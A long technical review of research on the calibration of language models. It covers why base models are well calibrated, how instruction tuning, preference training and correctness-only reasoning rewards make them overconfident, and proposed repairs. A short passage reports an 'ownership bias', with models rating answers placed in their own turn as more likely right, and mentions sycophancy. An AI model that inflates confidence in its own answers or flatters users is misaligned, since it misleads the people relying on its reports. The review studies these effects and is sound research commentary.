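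$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\tau(c)}\, p(z \mid x) & \text{if } z \text{ is in the largest group,} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ gives each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. Here the factor $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. It reduces the Paris group from 0.70 to 0.45, which is 60% of the new total of 0.75. Log loss falls by the same 0.023 per question as before, regardless of which wording the correct text used.

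The theorem states that a model is calibrated in this sense on a set of questions if and only if no choice of $\tau$ lowers its log loss on that set. For questions at one confidence level $c$, the loss initially changes at a rate equal to $c$ minus the accuracy as $\tau$ increases from zero. If confidence is higher than accuracy, a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss, and if confidence is lower, a small positive $\tau$ does. If the two are equal, no $\tau$ helps, because the loss curves upward in both directions. The result holds for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers. The authors also prove an approximate version.

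The second link is Nakkiran and colleagues' assumption that no easily learned correction could lower a base model's loss. By "easily learned" they mean that a developer could teach the model the correction with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. As partial support, they cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and others. Roughly, it shows that if small networks can express a correction, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks produces a network that the correction can't improve. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

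The third link concerns which corrections are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to turn "make Paris answers less likely" into changes to the next token's probability. The authors prove that the correction multiplies each candidate token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model writes that token next. In the example, "Paris" as the first token has $g = 1$ and a factor of 0.643, while "Rome" has $g = 0$ and a factor of 1. "It's" could lead to any of the cities. If it leads to Paris 70% of the time, its factor is 0.75, and after rescaling its probability stays the same.

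The correction is therefore simple to compute for a model that can estimate, at every point in its answer, where it is heading. This shows that a network can represent the correction, but not that training would find it, so the result is weaker than the theory needs.

Together, the links predict that a base model will be calibrated if, before writing the first token, it can estimate how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. Such an estimate is plausible for a question like the capital of France, but much less plausible for a long calculation, where the model has to work through the steps to find its answer. If the model can't make the estimate, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration, but doesn't rule it out.

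### The test on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, with up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. Anthropic's study also used two of the datasets, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The other two were OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level mathematics, and SimpleQA, which contains factual questions that its builders chose to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

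The authors asked for answers in three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. They measured calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of using bins.

Only base models giving short or one-sentence answers were reliably well calibrated, and this held for nearly all such runs across the four question sets. The figures below are calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for three sizes of Qwen3. "Post-trained" means the version Alibaba tuned to follow instructions.

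| Model size | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Post-trained, short | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base models' direct answers have calibration errors of 0.03 or less. Part of that may be noise, since the largest group in a sample of 50 tends to be slightly bigger than its true share. The post-trained models' short answers have errors of about 0.94, which means almost complete confidence in answers that were nearly all wrong. I would not read much into the exact figure, because some models, Qwen's especially, wrote out their reasoning even when asked for a single word. The authors discarded short-style mathematics responses longer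 than 15 characters, so the remaining answers may not be typical. One-sentence answers don't have this problem, and their errors are still very large, at about 0.5.

Reasoning raised the base models' calibration error from about 0.02 to 0.2 or more, but reduced the post-trained models' error from about 0.5 on one-sentence answers to between 0.10 and 0.15. The post-trained models probably improved because reasoning helped them answer more questions correctly, which brought their accuracy closer to their already high confidence.

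The base models became underconfident when they reasoned. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right almost every time, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples. Suppose the most common answer makes up 60% of the samples and is always right. Then 60% is much too low as a forecast of whether the most common answer is right, but it is exactly the chance that one randomly chosen sample is right. A user who asks once would therefore find the model's sampled confidence accurate, so this kind of miscalibration is less harmful than you would expect from the error figures.

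The authors also tested the condition that a model can estimate its answers in advance. They used LoRA to train a copy of each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the original model's own answers to GSM8K problems. For step-by-step answers, the copy had to give the final answer immediately, without the reasoning. They then compared the copy's log loss with the lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of the original model's answers (a measure of how spread out they are). The further a copy was from that minimum, the worse the original model's calibration tended to be.

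This gives 15 combinations of model size and answer style. The copies did badly on the step-by-step combinations, which also had high calibration errors. That fits the theory, but reasoning differs from direct answering in many ways, so this doesn't establish that the condition is what matters. The 0.5-billion model's one-sentence answers are more informative, because they were also hard for its copy to predict and the model was poorly calibrated on them even though it did no reasoning. But this is a single case, and all 15 combinations come from one question set.

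### Instruction tuning and preference training

Post-trained models have usually had several kinds of training, so comparing them with base models doesn't show which kind harmed calibration. The theory's correction argument could still apply to instruction tuning, which normally uses log loss on example answers, but preference training does not use a proper loss on text.

To separate the two, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, the same model after instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned model after preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is the study's cleanest evidence on the effect of preference training, but it covers only one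 family of models and one training method.

In the abstract of the paper's conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues conclude more broadly that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration. Other work suggests that instruction tuning with log loss can break it on its own. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compared open models on the MMLU exam questions and found that the instruction-tuned versions were visibly overconfident, whichever set of examples the developers had used to tune them. Zhu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning generally worsened calibration, and that longer tuning worsened it further in almost all their experiments. Longer pre-training on large and varied text improved calibration.

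These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees calibration only on questions like those where corrections can't lower the loss any further. Training on a few thousand similar examples can reward confidence that would be a mistake on an exam. In line with this, Zhu and colleagues found that tuning on Alpaca, whose examples are repetitive in format and content, harmed calibration most, and that tuning on a more varied set harmed it less. Tuning with LoRA, which changes fewer parameters, also did less harm than tuning the whole model.

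*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* also tested a remedy, label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less than 100% probability to the token in the example and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. It reduced calibration error in every model tested and had a negligible effect on accuracy. This somewhat complicates the idea that proper scoring protects calibration, because a model trained with label smoothing does best by reporting probabilities flatter than the true ones. In this case, with a narrow set of training examples, the slightly wrong target worked better than the correct one.

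### The assumption about training data

Strictly, the theory implies calibration only on the model's training distribution. Nobody trains a base model only on GSM8K, and calibration over all of a model's training text doesn't guarantee calibration on any one part of it. Suppose a model is 70% confident on two kinds of question, and is right on 90% of the first and 50% of the second. If the two are equally common, it is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 points on each.

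Nakkiran and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. The model could then lower its loss by making a separate correction for each kind of question, provided it can tell the kinds apart. They expect this to hold in their experiments because the four sets are easy to distinguish. But each prompt also began with five solved examples from the same set, which makes the kind of question even easier to identify. Ordinary users rarely provide such examples, and the study did not test questions without them.

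The assumption is weakest for rare kinds of question. Correcting a model's confidence on a topic that hardly appears in the training text lowers its average loss very little, so training pushes only weakly toward the correction. The good results on SimpleQA are some evidence that calibration extends to obscure facts, since its questions are hard by design. But they are short factual questions with known answers, which are common in text.

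Another problem arises when the text itself is wrong. The theorem defines accuracy as agreement with the answers in the data, so, as in Anthropic's study, it does not separate what people write from what is true. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their theory to apply to TruthfulQA, for example, because its questions invite common misconceptions. But Anthropic's largest models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA. That test was multiple-choice, so it does not directly test the theory, but it shows that models can be calibrated where the theory does not guarantee it.

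The guarantee also applies only to the calibration of the largest group's share, so in the example it would cover the 70% for Paris but not the 20% for Rome. Correcting every group separately would require too many corrections for a model to learn from a realistic amount of data. The theory does not cover stated confidence.

The guarantee no longer applies when a developer continues training with an objective that is not a proper scoring rule, such as a reward for preferred or correct answers. Such a reward doesn't push a model's probabilities to match its accuracy, and it can favour putting nearly all the probability on one answer. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive this training, not that it must fail.

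## Base models against their post-trained versions

Papers on post-training and calibration usually cite two reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One plots GPT-4's accuracy against its confidence on a subset of MMLU exam questions before post-training, and the other does the same after post-training. Confidence is the token probability of each answer letter. OpenAI describes the base model as highly calibrated and writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

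The report gives no ECE values. It lists preference training as part of the process but doesn't give the model's size or the training method, so a reader can't tell which stage hurt calibration. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI used elsewhere in the report, the base and post-trained models did equally well on average. If that also holds for the MMLU subset, post-training changed the model's probabilities but left its answers about as accurate as before.

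### Six open models

Developers have since released many models in both base and post-trained form, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They ran each model on MMLU in three ways:

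- the base model, with a plain text prompt
- the post-trained model, with the same plain prompt
- the post-trained model in its chat format, which adds markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's and is how people normally use these systems.

The paper calls the post-trained versions "instruction-tuned", but they are the developers' released models, which can have had preference training as well.

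| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat format | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
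| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 after post-training and 0.220 with the chat format added. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report the total rise as 15.8%, meaning percentage points; ECE more than tripled. Post-training itself added 13.1 of those points and the chat format added 2.7.

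The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but the numbers only make sense for the top answer. In the chat format, the smaller Gemma was right 58% of the time. A model with that accuracy that gave 100% to every answer it chose would have a top-answer ECE and Brier score of 0.42 each, almost exactly what the paper reports for the smaller Gemma. Over all four options, both scores would be 0.21.

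The sample also looks small. Fifteen of the study's eighteen accuracy figures are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that it used 285 questions, five for each MMLU subject. With that many questions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.06 by chance. Most of the base models are therefore hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones. Most of the increases in ECE after post-training, however, are much too large to be noise.

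Among base models, the larger one had a lower ECE in Llama and Qwen, by less than 0.01 each, and a higher ECE in Gemma. I would treat the first two differences as noise, and perhaps the third as well.

After post-training, the larger model had lower ECE in all three families, by 0.06 for Llama, 0.10 for Qwen and 0.18 for Gemma in the chat format. The larger models' higher accuracy explains this difference. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That comes to about 86% for the smaller Llama model and 90% for the larger one, 97% for both Qwen models, and 99% or more for both Gemma models. The larger models were no less confident than the smaller ones, but they were right more often. The same pattern appeared in the stated confidence of small models.

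All six base models have lower (better) Brier scores than a constant forecast that always predicts the model's average accuracy. In the chat format, only the two Llama models still do. The larger Qwen does slightly worse than the constant forecast, at 0.143 against 0.140. The smaller Gemma scores 0.416, whereas a constant forecast of 58%, its average accuracy, scores 0.243.

### Confidence in its own answers

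Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly how sure they were, using the three methods below. They asked about each of a question's four options in turn. In one version of the prompt, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given that answer, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. The table below shows average ECE over the six models. These scores cover all four options, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

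| How the researchers asked | Base model | Post-trained, answer shown as its own | Post-trained, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| A percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The post-trained models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, by an average of 16 percentage points with the first method, 18 with the second and 27 with the third. Because exactly one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

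The effect also appeared on GSM8K math problems, TruthfulQA, and MMLU questions without listed options. In a smaller test, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 8 to 22 points higher for answers presented as its own.

The researchers call this an ownership bias, and suggest that a model implicitly treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have been confident about. The name is a little misleading, because the researchers wrote the answers into the assistant's turn, including three wrong ones per question. The test therefore measures the effect of a text's position in the conversation. The wording also differed slightly, since one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The effect is just as real for users, who always see the model's answers in the assistant's turn. It is also awkward for the argument about conflict, since two systems with this bias could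 rate the same claim differently just because one of them had made it.

Earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would predict the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that sycophancy isn't the dominant factor when a model is asked for its confidence.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

There are several explanations for this effect of post-training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the reward model, the part of preference training that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher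 score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the bad answer had a high score and the good answer a low one, the models chose the bad answer far more often than they did without scores.

A system trained with such a reward should learn to state high confidence. In line with this, Leng and colleagues found that two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stated a wide range of confidence levels on commonsense questions before preference training and mostly very high ones afterwards.

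The link to calibration is weaker than the paper suggests. In its table, the Llama 3 model's ECE fell after preference training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method) in 9 of 12 comparisons with the instruction-tuned starting point, across six question sets and two prompt styles. The Mistral model's ECE mostly changed very little. The paper nevertheless says that PPO raised ECE.

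During preference training, the Llama model's ECE on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.437 to 0.257, while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Adding ECE to accuracy puts its average confidence at about 98% or higher both before and after. The model was therefore already almost certain of its answers before preference training, and its calibration improved because it got more of them right.

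The ordinary PPO runs also never included prompts for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little chance to act directly. A third version of the model, trained with the same uncorrected reward model but with a score requested in a quarter of the single-turn prompts, gives a better test. This time ECE ended up higher than at the start in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama. With direct answers, AUROC was within 0.025 of chance on all six question sets. That is good evidence that the bias does harm when training rewards stated confidence, but it doesn't show that the bias explains the damage in ordinary preference training.

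It also can't directly explain GPT-4's diagrams or the first Mainz table, because both use the token probabilities of answer letters and no one asked the models to state anything.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that does apply to token probabilities. They start from a known fault of preference training called preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. A model that matched those people would give $y_w$ 70% of the probability that the two answers share. After preference training, models typically go further:

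$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer to the prompt $x$, and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. The model comes to give one answer a high probability and the other very little. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

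The mechanism is plausible and fits the Gemma figures well, but the evidence for it is limited. The study tested four models, whose top-answer ECE after preference training was between 0.142 and 0.201. The researchers chose these models partly because the models were notably badly calibrated. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests and because Meta had not released clear versions from each training stage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for that model in the chat format, though differences in prompt wording may account for some of the disagreement. The main experiments test a remedy for overconfidence, not whether models with more preference collapse are worse calibrated on exams.

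### Narrow instruction data

Zhu and colleagues attribute poor calibration to narrow instruction data such as Alpaca, which is used before preference training begins. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Alpaca and on a more varied set, OpenAssistant, after cutting both to the same size. Alpaca's makers had OpenAI's GPT-3 expand 175 examples written by people into 52,000. OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by thousands of volunteers.

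When the responses were converted into numerical representations of their meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly, which suggests that Alpaca's were less varied. Because the experiment compared one narrow synthetic set with one varied human set, it doesn't show that synthetic data in general is bad for calibration. A varied synthetic set might do no more harm than OpenAssistant's volunteer conversations did.

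A little instruction tuning can improve calibration. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, probably because it had learned to follow the format of the questions. But ECE rose rapidly in later passes.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the Alpaca-tuned model three rounds of preference training with PPO, and found no significant further damage.

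### Where the explanations conflict

That last result is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference training causes the loss of calibration. But in Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison, preference training was the more harmful stage.

I don't think the 2023 result should count for much against the others. The model had already been through three passes of the most harmful data, so it had less room to get worse. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, the gentler of their two tuning methods, for the preference training. The preference data also came from ranked responses to the same Alpaca prompts. Mild preference training on a badly damaged model could easily show no effect.

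The studies also measured confidence in different ways. Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities, as did Xiao and colleagues, while Nakkiran and colleagues used sampled confidence and Leng and colleagues used stated confidence. A reward model's bias toward high confidence scores should affect stated confidence most, and preference collapse should affect the other two. All of the proposed causes could be real even if none of them explains every result.

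My best guess is that instruction tuning on narrow data is enough to break calibration, and that preference training can make it worse, depending on how strongly developers apply it. Developers' choices clearly matter a lot. In the Mainz study, post-training in the chat format raised ECE by 0.05 for the larger Llama and by 0.36 for the smaller Gemma.

### Repairs

If post-training only changed the level of a model's confidence, a simple correction should restore its calibration, as adjusting a single temperature largely did in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. Xiao and colleagues compared such a correction with further training. They took 3,000 questions from MMLU and two sets of medical and science questions, and trained each model with log loss to predict the correct letter. They then tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same three sets and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a science set not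 used in training. The table shows top-answer ECE.

| Model | Same sets: no repair | Same sets: one temperature | Same sets: further training | ARC: no repair | ARC: one temperature | ARC: further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8 billion | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
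| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Further training worked better than a single temperature on the familiar sets for all four models, without reducing accuracy. Apple's theory roughly predicts this, since further training restores a proper scoring rule on questions like those in the test. On ARC, further training was much better for OLMo 2 and Mistral, but a single temperature was slightly better for the other two.

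A more intensive version, which also trained the models on the text of the questions, raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the familiar sets from 62% to 83% but left its ECE at 0.090. The paper interprets this as evidence that, above some level of accuracy, a model of a given kind cannot be perfectly calibrated. That can't be true in general for top answers, because the constant forecast has an ECE of zero at any accuracy and doesn't change any answers. A simpler interpretation is that the model had learned a lot about those particular question sets, since its accuracy on ARC rose by only two points.

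Leng and colleagues repaired the reward instead. In one of their two methods, the reward for an answer with stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for the answer with the confidence statement removed, and $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores. High confidence earns a bonus on an answer that scores better than average and a penalty on one that scores worse. On commonsense questions answered directly, this reduced the Llama model's ECE from 0.173 to 0.046, with accuracy unchanged at about 77%.

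But AUROC on those questions stayed at 0.58, so the model became no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The formula is also not a proper scoring rule. The bonus is linear in $s$, so a model that expects an answer to score above average does best by stating 100%, even if the answer is only slightly more likely than not to be good. The formula worked in these experiments, perhaps because training stopped long before the model had fully exploited it. With more thorough optimization, the model might end up stating only 0% and 100%.

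Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, left the model unchanged and gave every token its own temperature. A small network uses the model's internal state to predict how much to flatten or sharpen the next token's probabilities. Its training rewards high probability on tokens the model got right and an even spread over all tokens where the model was wrong. For Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model on MMLU, ECE was 0.298 without recalibration, 0.270 with one temperature for all tokens, and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. Accuracy was 47.4% in all three cases.

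The single temperature had so little effect here partly because it was fitted to ordinary instructions and answers. Most tokens in a response are filler, and the few that carry the answer need a different correction. Anthropic's researchers had applied theirs only to the answer letters.

### Does the knowledge survive?

These repairs suggest that a post-trained model may still contain information about how likely it is to be right, even though its confidence no longer reflects it. The adaptive temperatures are the best evidence for this. Xie and colleagues fitted them on general instructions, not on the exam or trivia questions used for testing, so the correction probably uses information already in the model.

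Brier scores give a rough idea of how useful the post-trained models' probabilities are. Across three models and three question sets, the models' own probabilities beat a constant forecast in 3 of 9 cases without recalibration and in 5 of 9 with adaptive temperatures. On TruthfulQA, all three models did worse than the constant forecast even with adaptive temperatures, although Xie and colleagues had cut the 7-billion-parameter Llama's ECE on that set from 0.507 to 0.197.

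Changing only the prompt can also recover a good deal of calibration. When the Mainz researchers presented an answer as the user's, the ECE of the models' confidence phrases fell by more than half, to below the base models' figure. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear difference in general between the models' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones.

Xiao and colleagues gave the models 3,000 correct answers during further training, so it's impossible to separate recovered knowledge from new knowledge. The good results on ARC suggest that the models learned more than those particular questions, but a model could learn a general lesson from them, such as "be less sure of exam answers", without recovering anything it had lost.

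Stated confidence may have been a poor guide to which answers were correct even before preference training. In the experiments by Leng and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama model's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.65 before preference training, depending on the question set and prompt, and it was about as low afterwards. Because the model could barely rank its own answers to begin with, we can't tell from these results whether later training destroys that ability. Ideally, someone would measure AUROC for a base model and again after each stage of its post-training, using the same questions and the same kind of confidence.

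Other repairs take the missing information from the base model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing any parameters. A 2025 method by Luo, Wang and others, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe, also relies on the base model's good calibration and needs no labeled answers. These methods are attractive in practice, but even if they work perfectly, they only show that the base model has the information, not whether the post-trained model kept it.

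They also need access to the base model. Xiao and colleagues point out that in many cases only the final preference-trained model is available.

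## Training for correct reasoning: an experiment on Qwen3-8B and its rivals

Reasoning training replaces the reward model of preference training with a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the reward model's bias toward confident wording, but it doesn't restore a proper scoring rule.

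### How the reward works

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied the effect on calibration. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method of reasoning training, which repeats these steps for each question:

1. The model writes a group of responses, eight in this study.
2. A program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
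3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight responses are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive scores and lowers it in the others.

A lucky guess and a sound derivation both score +1.73, because the program checks only the final answer. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

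Log loss treats confidence differently. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 questions apart, and the answer is A for 60 of them and B for the other 40. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its log loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, which is calibrated. Its expected reward under the 1-or-0 rule is

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Answering A 60% of the time earns 0.52 per question, and always answering A earns 0.60. A model that has fully adapted to the reward therefore answers A every time. Its sampled confidence is 100%, and it is right 60% of the time.

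The reward also ignores the model's stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model calls it 55% or 99% likely. Fan, Gao and colleagues note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) that, as a result, nothing in the objective discourages confident errors.

### What happened to Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its extended "thinking" mode switched off, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps using GRPO. They measured calibration on AIME 2024, a US competition for strong high-school students. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training.

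They also report a rise in what they call positive calibration error (PCE), from 0.312 to 0.362. PCE is the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They prefer it to ECE, which can fall just because a model gets more answers right.

These figures warrant caution because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points of accuracy. Sampling several responses to each problem makes the estimate less noisy but adds no new problems. The PCE figures also match the paper's averages over five competition and exam sets. For AIME 2024 alone, the paper's main table shows PCE rising from 0.431 to 0.505.

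Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but a 500-token solution would need an average of about 0.9997 per token to reach 0.88, so the figures look more like per-token averages. Either way, like the scores that Tao and colleagues used, they mostly reflect how predictable the wording is. GRPO makes the tokens of successful responses more probable, so a model that has settled on one way of writing solutions would score higher even if it were no surer of its answers.

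The reported numbers are also inconsistent. By the paper's formula, PCE can't exceed ECE, but after GRPO the table gives a PCE of 0.505 and an ECE of 0.370 on AIME 2024. The calculation must differ from the formula, perhaps by averaging only over the overconfident bins. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so with an accuracy of 42.5% and an ECE of 0.370, average confidence on AIME 2024 was at most 79.5%. The figure of 0.98 must therefore come from other questions or another calculation.

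ECE improved over the five sets, falling from 0.31 to about 0.25, while accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. In ten further comparisons, on Llama 3.1 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, GRPO lowered ECE in nine. The ECE of stated confidence also fell, from 0.435 to 0.372. However, confidence became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, and that of token probability fell from nearly 0.8 to 0.75.

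### The argument from the best policy

Ma and colleagues call overconfidence a structural consequence of this kind of training. Their argument begins with a single question $x$. The expected reward is the total probability of the correct responses:

$$J(x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Its maximum is 1, and the proof in Ma and colleagues' appendix shows that a policy reaches it whenever all its probability is on correct responses. They nevertheless conclude that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response.

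Even a policy that does put everything on one correct response isn't overconfident. It is 100% confident and always right, which is perfect calibration.

The argument needs a further step to explain the overconfidence. A network's probabilities change gradually as the question changes, but altering one number in a problem usually alters its answer. A model that is almost certain of its response to a training question will therefore be almost certain of a similar response to a slightly different question, where that response may be wrong. This means the argument is mainly about unfamiliar problems. Ma and colleagues cover this step in a few lines and don't work out how far the certainty extends. The example with answers A and B doesn't need this step, because there the model lacks the information to tell the questions apart and the reward itself favours certainty.

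### The argument from conflicting gradients

Ma and colleagues also argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull a model in opposite directions. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to a response, and let $c$ be the model's average confidence on a question. They prove that

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle_{F^{-1}} = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi),$$

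where $\ell$ is the penalty for miscalibration and $F^{-1}$ adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the model's probabilities. A negative value means that a step toward higher accuracy is a step away from calibration. This holds under two conditions: the model is overconfident on the question, and its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Intuitively, making right responses more probable also makes confident responses more probable. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.90 on right responses and 0.80 on wrong ones, or 0.84 overall. If training raises accuracy to 50% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 0.85, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model.

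But the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 0.44 to 0.35. The proof doesn't account for this because it differentiates the penalty only through confidence and leaves out the effect of rising accuracy. If the confidence of right and wrong responses stays fixed, each point of accuracy gained adds $d$ points of average confidence, where $d$ is the difference in confidence between right and wrong responses. Since $d$ can't be more than 1, the gap can't widen unless training also raises the confidence of right or wrong responses. The theorem is therefore consistent with a falling ECE, which is what the experiment mostly found.

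### Rewarding the stated number

If the reward ignores confidence, the obvious remedy is to reward confidence too. In 2025 Damani, Puri and others proposed adding a Brier score to the reward, a method called RLCR. The model states a confidence $c$ after its answer, and with $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it earns

$$r = z - (c - z)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (c-p)^2$. This is highest when $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model still does better by finding answers that are more likely to be right. In principle, the Brier term does not reduce accuracy.

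In training, though, one reward covers the whole response. A wrong answer stated at 0% earns 0, a wrong answer stated at 90% earns −0.81, and a right answer stated at 10% earns only 0.19. The reasoning in the two wrong responses may be equally bad, but GRPO updates the reasoning tokens as if one response were much better than the other. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8% with the Brier reward and 40.0% with plain GRPO when the model also had to state a confidence, a difference of about two problems.

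Their own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives the two parts of the response separate rewards. The reasoning and answer earn 1 or 0 as before. The stated number earns

$$r_c = -\,\bigl|\,c - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{z} + z)\,\bigr|,$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the share of right responses in the group of eight. Each reward affects only the tokens it belongs to. If two of the eight responses are right, the target is 0.625 for the right ones and 0.125 for the wrong ones. The group's share tells the model how hard the question is, and the response's own result teaches it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

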